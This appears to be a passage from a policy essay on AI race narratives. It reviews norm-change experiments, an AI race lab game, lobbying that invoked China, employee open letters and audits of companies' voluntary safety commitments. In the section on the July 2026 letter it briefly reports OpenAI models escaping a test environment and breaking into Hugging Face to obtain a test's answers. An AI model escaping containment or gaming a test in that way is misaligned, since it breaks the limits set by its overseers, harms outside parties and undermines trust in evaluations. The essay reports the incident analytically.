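*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found such a case in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives took a job. In a sample of young married men in Riyadh, 87% privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure, then offered every man a choice between a gift card and a service that would help his wife find work. Of the men told the figure, 32% chose the service,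 compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. The share who had such a job had not clearly changed.

This is better evidence than the label experiments that people's beliefs about others can keep them from doing something they already want to do. The conduct was real and lasted for months, and the message contained no argument about whether women should work. But a husband who signed up risked only his neighbours' disapproval, and he lost nothing if they kept their own wives at home. An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The method also works only if people hold a mistaken belief that it can correct. If the heads of AI companies already know that their rivals are worried, telling them again will do little.

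*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how many people have to change before the rest follow. Ten online groups played a naming game in which players met in changing pairs and earned money when both typed the same name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people instructed to insist on a different one. Minorities that reached about 25% of the group generally won over most of the others, while smaller ones failed to shift the convention.

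A quarter of five frontier developers would be little more than one company, so the number transfers poorly. In the naming game every name paid equally well, so players had no reason except habit to resist the new one. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports experiments in which breaking with the majority was costly. Many groups then stayed with a norm that had become bad for them. A model based on the gain from switching and the cost of standing out correctly predicted whether a group would change in 96% of cases. Most groups abandoned the norm when players were helped to reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. Public information therefore helped, but in a setting where the group as a whole stood to gain from switching.

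### An AI race in the laboratory

An experiment published in July 2026 more closely resembled a technology race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

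In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more at once:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

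Players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The rules may partly explain why the higher maximum had so little effect. A player who made one unsafe move in nine rounds against a rival who always played safe would win the whole prize, with a setback risk of about 7% under the 60% maximum and 10% under the 90% maximum.

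The higher rate in the 10% group is also less informative than it looks. The researchers added that group after the first results had come in, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. In regressions that account for nationality and other traits, the differences between the three groups in the later rounds are not statistically significant.

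After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. If a player had just played safe in a roughly level race, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 90%. But part of that increase may exist because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In the researchers' preregistered model, which allows for such differences, the increase is about 33% and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

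The evidence on the effect of falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In a version that left out players' opening moves, the effect was slightly smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimate was that a larger lead slightly raised the odds of an unsafe choice. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people race because their rivals do, but only weak evidence that trailing makes them reckless.

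Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model in which players tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more. It has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and copying the rival's previous move after either a safe or an unsafe opening. "Always unsafe" does best when the maximum risk is 10%, copying after an unsafe opening does best at 60%, and copying after a safe opening does best at 90%. The model matches the broad pattern of the results, but the match is best with a lot of random behaviour and only a weak tendency to imitate success.

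The model suggests a reason why opening moves might matter. Two copiers who both start safely or both start unsafely continue that way until the end, although the rule they follow after the opening is the same in either case. A shared story could plausibly influence the opening move, when players have no other information to guide them. The experiment could not test this, because every participant read the same instructions about supremacy.

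*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants played governments and technology companies trying to develop transformative AI. The companies usually ended up racing each other, and they tended to stress safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players usually cooperated only when governments forced them to, for instance through nationalisation or public-private partnerships, and even then they often deceived one another.

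These findings come from the recollections of the three lead facilitators, so there are no rates to compare with those of the later experiment. The designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and set the game in conditions resembling a race, so it is unsurprising that players raced. The gap between what companies told governments and what they did is more interesting because the players produced it themselves.

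### Stories and payoffs in the same experiment

Most of these studies change what people believe and leave the payoffs fixed, so they cannot show which matters more. Engel and Rand (2014), in *What does “clean” really mean?*, varied both. They had 809 Americans play a prisoner's dilemma once, online. Mutual cooperation always paid 20 cents each. In one version mutual defection paid 8 cents each and a lone defector got 28. In the other, defection was more tempting, paying 16 cents each or 36 to a lone defector. Some participants read a neutral description, some read that they were on a team, and some read that they were competing on price in a market. The regression results imply these rates of cooperation:

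| Description | Defection less tempting | Defection more tempting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74% | 54% |
| Team | 73% | 48% |
| Market competition | 57% | 39% |

Compared with the neutral description, the competitive story lowered cooperation by 17 points in one version of the game and 15 in the other. Changing the payoffs lowered it by about 21 points under the neutral description and 19 under the competitive story. The payoffs had a slightly larger effect than the story, but they changed by only a few cents, and a larger temptation might have widened the gap. The team story did not raise cooperation above the neutral description, apparently because people already assumed the game was about cooperating. If the same holds for AI companies, dropping talk of a race would help more than adding talk of partnership.

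In *Frames and Games*, Brandts and Schwieren (2004) had 144 students in Barcelona decide how much to contribute to a shared fund under ten sets of payoffs. Each student saw one of three descriptions of the fund. Average contributions depended more on the payoffs than on the wording, but one description led more people to give either everything or nothing, which the averages hid. The paper is a preliminary draft. Its descriptions contrasted helping the group with harming it, so it is only indirect evidence about stories of competition.

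Ghidoni and Suetens come closer to showing when expectations matter. They compared a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players moved at the same time with one in which they took turns. Taking turns leaves less doubt about what the other player is doing, and it raised cooperation by around 40 points when the incentives to cooperate were moderate. It made little difference when the incentives were very weak or very strong. This matches game theory, which predicts that beliefs about a rival decide the outcome only within a middle range of payoffs. However, the players could see each other's moves, which is more like verification than a change in the public story.

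The sums in these experiments are tiny compared with those at stake in AI. Engel and Rand's participants earned an average of 16 to 18 cents from the game itself. Higher stakes do not necessarily end cooperation. In *Friend or Foe?*, List (2006) studied a television game show with prizes from $200 to over $22,000, and both players defected in only about a quarter of 117 games. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* found that about half the players cooperated on another show. But the players on both shows had an audience, and neither study tested whether a different story would have changed their choices.

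The contestants also kept their own winnings and answered to nobody. A chief executive who cooperates and falls behind has to explain it to investors, who can replace her with someone less cooperative. But frontier developers deal with one another for years, and the Zurich results suggest that a label can matter more over repeated rounds than in a single choice. A closer test would run Fernández Domingos and Han's race with two sets of instructions, one about supremacy and one about a shared safety problem. It would let paid investors dismiss the players, and it would vary the size of the prize to find out how large it must be before the instructions stop making a difference.

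## How the story of an AI race spread and what it caused

AI companies and the officials they lobby built up the story of a race themselves over about nine years. Hearings, adverts and policy submissions record who used it and for what purpose.

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in November 2017, was an early discussion of the race narrative. It distinguishes the risks of the narrative from those of an actual race. The dangers it discusses include cutting corners on safety and a higher chance of conflict. The distinction is useful because talk of a race can do harm even when no race is under way, and companies can race without talking about it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the rhetoric had some basis, since industry research groups were competing for a limited pool of talented people and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in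 AI.

### From a Chinese plan to an American argument

That announcement came in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles took notice at once, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investigation draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it largely presents the critics' case, but it gives names, dates and sums:

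| When | Who used the China argument, and what they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman wanted billions in public funding for OpenAI and warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" | One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, wanted five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment | The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and the Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022 |
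| Early 2020s | The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI wanted a larger Pentagon budget for AI | Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| 2025 | OpenAI wanted faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules | The government's AI Action Plan called for faster construction and procurement |

The argument may not have caused everything in the right-hand column. The commission had asked for a fivefold rise, but the Pentagon's request only slightly more than doubled. China's plan could also have alarmed generals without Silicon Valley's arguments. A literature review, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, finds that the framing comes largely from officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security.

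Companies also used the race argument to oppose regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

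*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how the leading labs changed their public language. Their early statements promised benefits for all of humanity. Over the two years to August 2024, the labs and their investors increasingly described AI as a contest between nations and asked for support from the national security agencies. Werner's main example is a Washington Post article in which Altman, who had spoken in 2023 of a project to benefit everyone, warned of what China would do with a lead in AI and called for huge investment in infrastructure.

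Altman had already made the China argument to intelligence officials in 2017. By 2024, the audience for the argument may have changed more than his belief in it. Werner thinks Altman and Amodei sincerely believe that the winner takes all. Werner also thinks the China argument is about the only reliable way to win support from both parties in Washington.

Counting how often companies used race language each year would be the simplest way to date the change, but nobody seems to have done it. *RheFrameDetect* (2021) describes software that could help with such a count. It searches news articles for passages that discuss AI and describe competition between two or more actors. It would flag a sentence about a Chinese company that often beats DeepMind in contests, but not a sentence about the US-China trade war that is unrelated to AI.

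*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes themes, rather than word counts, in 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach finds that they used shared narratives to dismiss other approaches to regulation as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Because the study covers only two years of hearings, it can't establish when this language became common.

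### The 2025 submissions and the Action Plan

In early 2025, the Trump administration asked for advice on a national plan for AI. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's reply, which cites China to support every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) compares the reply with those of other companies. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", Google wrote of a "global AI competition", and Anthropic supported the effort to strengthen American dominance.

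The companies used the story to support different requests. OpenAI and Google wanted protection from a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic wanted fewer barriers to deployment and more energy, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly. Abiri calls the deregulatory version of the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race.

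The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan. They include removing regulatory barriers and discouraging states from regulating AI.

Language from the companies' submissions appeared in the plan four months later, but the companies may have taken it from the government. In January 2025, Trump had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google's submission quoted that phrase with approval. Any company making a submission had good reason to present whatever it wanted as a way to beat China. The submissions are therefore better evidence of what companies thought would persuade the government than of whether the companies influenced the government or the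 government influenced them.

The argument also failed at least once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and supporters warned that the United States would lose the race without it. Lawfare quotes adverts for a moratorium that said "we can't let China get the upper hand". Congress did not enact the House measure.

People who agree there is a race can also draw opposite conclusions from it. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei says selling advanced chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepts controls on the most advanced chips but sees an opportunity to spread American technology worldwide. Nvidia goes further and says America "wins" by sharing its technology. Each position suits the company that holds it, since AMD and Nvidia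 sell chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that want to buy them.

### Whether the talk came before the spending

Race language came before most of the spending. Altman was using it by 2017. The Intercept (2019) reported that Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, called in 2019 for an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race. But language from 2017 also came before nearly everything else in modern AI, including the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave investors a much more obvious reason to spend.

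The public money the argument may have secured was also small by the industry's standards. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Export controls are better evidence that the story changed behavior. They reduced American chipmakers' sales, so the profit motive does not explain them. Transformer attributes the 2022 controls partly to a belief among officials that whichever country first built AGI would gain irreversible dominance. For roughly three years, the race story outweighed the chipmakers' commercial interest. The Trump administration then moved to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and it used the same story to justify the sales. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift partly to American technology companies that had reached the limits of what they could earn under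 the controls.

### Whether China responded to American talk

Werner argues that the more the West describes AI as a contest with one winner, the more China feels it must speed up, which in turn confirms Western fears. British experts make a similar argument in an essay collection covered by Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

However, the Chinese measures that Werner lists were responses to American policy. After the chip controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund. This was its third such fund in a decade, so China had been building up its own chip industry well before the controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* also describes American controls and Chinese countermeasures as driving each other. Talk of a race could still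 have contributed indirectly by helping to bring about the controls.

Chinese leaders had their own race story. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In July 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Some scholars think the regulators dropped the requirement to help Chinese companies compete. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese officials make such decisions in private.

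The most direct sign that American statements affected debate in China is an anecdote in Transformer's investigation. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a manuscript from May 2025, challenges the idea that the United States and China are racing for a decisive advantage, and warns that belief in such a race could bring one about. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, report that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is imminent, that the top leaders have not made it a national priority, and that there is no sign of a Manhattan Project for AI. China's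 main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. As late as October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

The two halves of this argument are in tension. American companies and officials have talked about an AGI race with China for several years. If talk were enough to start a race, China should be showing signs of joining by now, so evidence that it is not racing is also evidence that the prophecy has not yet fulfilled itself. A critic can answer that the effect is slow, or that China would join only once its leaders believed AGI was close. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested something like this in slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), which describe AGI as a speculative prospect that may at some point seem imminent.

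### Whether profit alone would have been enough

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is real, but that American companies are racing one another and using China as the justification. Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. If the superpower race stopped, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for customers, staff and investors. Profit therefore seems enough to explain most of the companies' speed.

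The profit motive alone might not have kept regulation so light. A company can persuade legislators much more easily by warning that safety tests will help China than by complaining that the tests will reduce its earnings. If the race story worked, it was probably mainly by discouraging officials from making rapid development more expensive. It could have affected companies' incentives in this way even if no one inside them believed it.

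Treating AI as a matter of national security has also cost a company money. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. The Internet Governance Project argues that the race narrative encourages this kind of intervention by tying digital technology to national security. But one of the models was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, which could have worried officials even if nobody had described AI as a race with China.

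### The case that the rivalry is real

A warning can be true even if companies profit from it. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, so OpenAI's warning about that date had a basis. Chinese developers have also come close to American ones. Abiri, who opposes the race argument, cites a performance gap that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI briefly had the top-ranked open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on an independent index, and its low prices attracted business customers.

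The rivalry would matter even if nobody ever built superintelligence. McBride warns in *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* that China could greatly extend its global influence by using AI throughout its economy. American officials also cannot safely assume that a country with strong models and a powerful state will stay out of an AGI race just because it has not joined yet. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster AGI development could even make relations between the powers more stable.

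None of this establishes that whoever finishes first wins for good, the claim in the race narrative that makes slowing down look disastrous. A permanent win would require AI to speed up AI research so much that no one could ever catch the leader. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh himself calls it plausible that a lead could at some point become permanent. The shrinking gap that Abiri cites suggests that this had not happened by 2025. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also accepts that the competition is real but questions whether there is a finish line that brings lasting advantage.

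### "The Chinese won't pause"

On 8 September 2026, Bessent said that the United States can't pause because China won't. He had made a similar case in June, as reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). His argument does not distinguish between a pause by China alone and one that binds both countries. China might well refuse to stop while American companies carried on, but that does not settle whether it would refuse a joint pause. American companies also have some room to slow down, since they control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10%, according to Foreign Affairs.

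By then, some of the people who had spread the argument wanted a way out of the race. Two days before Bessent spoke, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Amodei had told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values, but in September 2026 he called for a slower pace. Bessent rejected a slowdown within days of that call, for much the same reason Amodei had given Congress. Nobody can show that Bessent got the argument from the companies, but they had spent years repeating it in Washington, and it now made it harder for some of them to get the government help they wanted.

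Bessent's government was soon more flexible than his statement implied. Eight days later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it was open to discussing shared AI risks with China. Trump and Xi agreed that month on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said a new dialogue on superintelligence would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. The race story therefore did not rule out cooperation, but neither alerts nor shared testing methods require either country to slow down, and the story may still have kept a pause off the agenda.

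## Open letters and surveys of people in AI

Employees of AI companies could be underestimating how many of their peers share their views, as the Saudi husbands did. If most of them privately want a slower pace but wrongly think that most of their colleagues and rivals don't, a public statement could change what their companies do without changing anyone's mind about the pace. Open letters and surveys give some idea of whether this hidden agreement exists.

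### Four letters

Between March 2023 and July 2026, four public statements on the dangers of advanced AI attracted wide attention. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised the first and third. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, organised the second. The fourth came from employees of AI companies.

| Date | What it called for | Industry leaders who signed | What companies then did |
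|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model | Elon Musk | No leading developer paused, and Musk launched xAI in July |
| May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July |
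| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it | None of the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind | Developers kept building more powerful models |
| July 2026 | Government support for tools to pace automated AI development | Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta | Heads of four leading developers endorsed pacing in September |

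The heads of the leading companies signed when a statement required nothing specific of their companies. The 2023 pause letter called on labs to pause for six months, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it. In May 2023, well within those six months, Google announced that it was training its Gemini model. The 2025 call for a ban drew over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but those three leaders did not sign it either. They may have had honest objections to a ban, but people who support caution only when it requires little of them would be expected to make the same choices.

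The letters' effects are hard to separate from those of other events. The White House had summoned several chief executives in early May 2023, before the extinction statement appeared, so the July commitments might have happened anyway. The 2026 letter came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. That incident could have alarmed executives even without a letter.

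### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI may soon automate AI research, after which its capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. Society may therefore need the option to "buy time". But each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development everywhere. The signers ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to do this.

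The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some of the press described the letter differently. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that top staff had urged the government to slow AI development. The error matters because a statement can create common knowledge only of what people think it says. An executive who saw only the headline would have thought a rival's staff had asked for more than they did.

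John Schulman signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge". He also wrote that he would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved. Whether they start would be a useful test of the claim that shared narratives affect what companies do, since they could begin this work without a law and at modest cost.

The letter also publicises the less helpful idea that no company can risk slowing down alone, which is central to the race narrative. More than a thousand insiders signed the letter. Reminding companies that they all feel pressure to keep going gives none of them a reason to expect restraint from the others. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a comment on the letter's website, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Yet OpenAI had just done so to some extent. According to Axios, Altman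 said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its own model training.

The signers disagreed about how far pacing should go. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam signed without knowing what form the tools should take, and hopes they won't become excessive.

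Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* calls this breadth an achievement. He thinks the drafters kept the wording ambiguous on purpose, and that the letter says about as much as so many prominent people would sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complains that "emerging risks" could refer either to models that hack companies or to machines that replace humanity. Both have a point, because vaguer wording attracts more signatures, but a rival learns less from each one about what the signer would accept.

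### How many signed

A copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier* from the evening of publication has 1,134 entries, of which 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The researcher Andrew Trask compared slightly later counts with the number of people on LinkedIn who gave each company as their employer. Mowshowitz quotes his figures:

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
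|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and the totals include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers. Google's share is probably too high, because its signers include staff from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, but the total of 10,219 is far below Google's full workforce. Mowshowitz points out that the share among senior researchers was much higher than 4%.

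Even so, the letter doesn't show whether most staff support or oppose pacing. Some of the 96% who didn't sign may disagree with it, while others may never have seen it or may avoid petitions on principle.

The growth of the list is a weak test of whether employees had been hiding their agreement. If thousands had held back because they thought they were alone, many should have signed once they saw a thousand names, including those of their own chief scientists. But the list had 1,324 names on 2 August, according to Simon Willison's blog, only 17% more than on the first evening. Many of these people may already have signed on the first day, and others may have seen little point in adding their names to a letter that was already in the news. Still, the figures seem more consistent with a campaign that had found most of its supporters early than with a hidden majority.

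Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 (24%) were anonymous. This is a better sign that some employees expected disapproval, although people also keep their names off petitions to avoid harassment or publicity. Their caution is notable because the letter was safer to sign than most staff protests. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

In an open letter described in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Agreements like these could produce pluralistic ignorance, because colleagues may mistake contractually required silence for a lack of concern. But a worried employee may also stay silent for fear of legal trouble, and learning that others are worried too would not remove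 that fear.

The list is also least informative about the companies whose plans are hardest to guess. Nearly half the signers worked at Anthropic, which already had a reputation for caution. Mowshowitz notes that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing, and no large Chinese developer was among the most-represented employers. In the five-lab example from the section on game theory, pacing is the wrong choice for four labs if the fifth keeps racing.

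### What surveys show

A survey can reach people who would never sign an open letter. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues compared Anthropic's staff with the American public. They surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults in August 2026, asking both groups mostly the same questions (Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026). Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

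So Anthropic's staff largely agree that very capable AI is close. The race narrative depends on this belief, because there is no urgency to build very capable AI first if it is decades away. But the belief supports caution equally well, and the survey's main findings concern what AI will be able to do rather than how fast companies should build it. The survey also covers only one company, and its respondents amount to about 24% of Trask's headcount for Anthropic.

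The best-known survey of AI researchers in general is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), led by Katja Grace, who also asked why company leaders don't simply agree to pause. It surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Evidently, many researchers can see a serious danger without wanting to slow down, so counting worried people will overstate support for pacing. The answers date from late 2023, before AI wrote most of the leading companies' code, and opinion may well have changed since.

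In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a "night and day" difference between the optimism of AI experts and the apprehension of the American public.

The public shows the clearest majority for a slower pace. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Most supporters of each party agreed that it is too fast. Their reasons probably differ from those of the employees who signed the July letter. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state, and 64% of respondents shared it. Voters with such concerns can put pressure on officials, and so affect companies' incentives, without knowing or caring what people inside the companies believe.

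### Whether the agreement was hidden

The strongest evidence for pluralistic ignorance is that the July letter surprised people who follow the companies closely. Mowshowitz took it as a sign that support was stronger than he and others had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, became substantially more optimistic that the world would choose a cautious path. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed, was glad to find a "consensus across labs". If well-informed observers underestimated the support, employees at rival companies probably did too.

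The company leaders Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Hassabis and Amodei said in January 2026 that they would favour a joint pause. Each therefore already had good reason to know that the others were worried, but they lacked assurance that this worry would lead to restraint once restraint became expensive. A letter can do little to provide that assurance, because it doesn't bind the people who sign it.

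Employees and leaders could still lack common knowledge even if nobody was mistaken. Unlike private conversations, a public list helps with this because everyone on it can see who else has seen it. In July, support for developing tools became common knowledge, but that support fell far short of a promise to use them.

Researchers could test for hidden agreement by asking staff at each developer whether they would support a joint slowdown, then asking them to guess what share of their colleagues and of their rivals' staff would say yes. If the guesses were well below the true figures, that would be pluralistic ignorance. The researchers could then reveal the true figures to a random half of the staff, as the experimenters did in Riyadh, and see whether that half acted differently. Even if they did, their companies might not change course.

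The conduct they looked for would have to involve some sacrifice, because signing does not. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote when he signed that he used to wish big training gains were easier to find and now "kind of" wishes they were harder. A researcher can sincerely feel that way and still keep looking for them. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, is also on the July list. His colleagues and Anthropic's rivals learned far more about his views from his departure than from his signature.

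## Audits of voluntary commitments by AI companies

A company gives up almost nothing by signing an open letter. Companies have also made more specific safety promises, some of which outsiders can check. These checks are the closest thing to a record of whether developers meet their own public standards of responsible conduct.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. No law enforced the commitments, and nobody set up a way to monitor them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the promises of all 16 companies with what each had published by the end of 2024.

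The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording the companies had agreed to. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average scores varied widely:

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark audio and images that AI has generated | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
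| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them, known as red-teaming | 35% |
| Help solve major social problems and educate the public about AI | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% |

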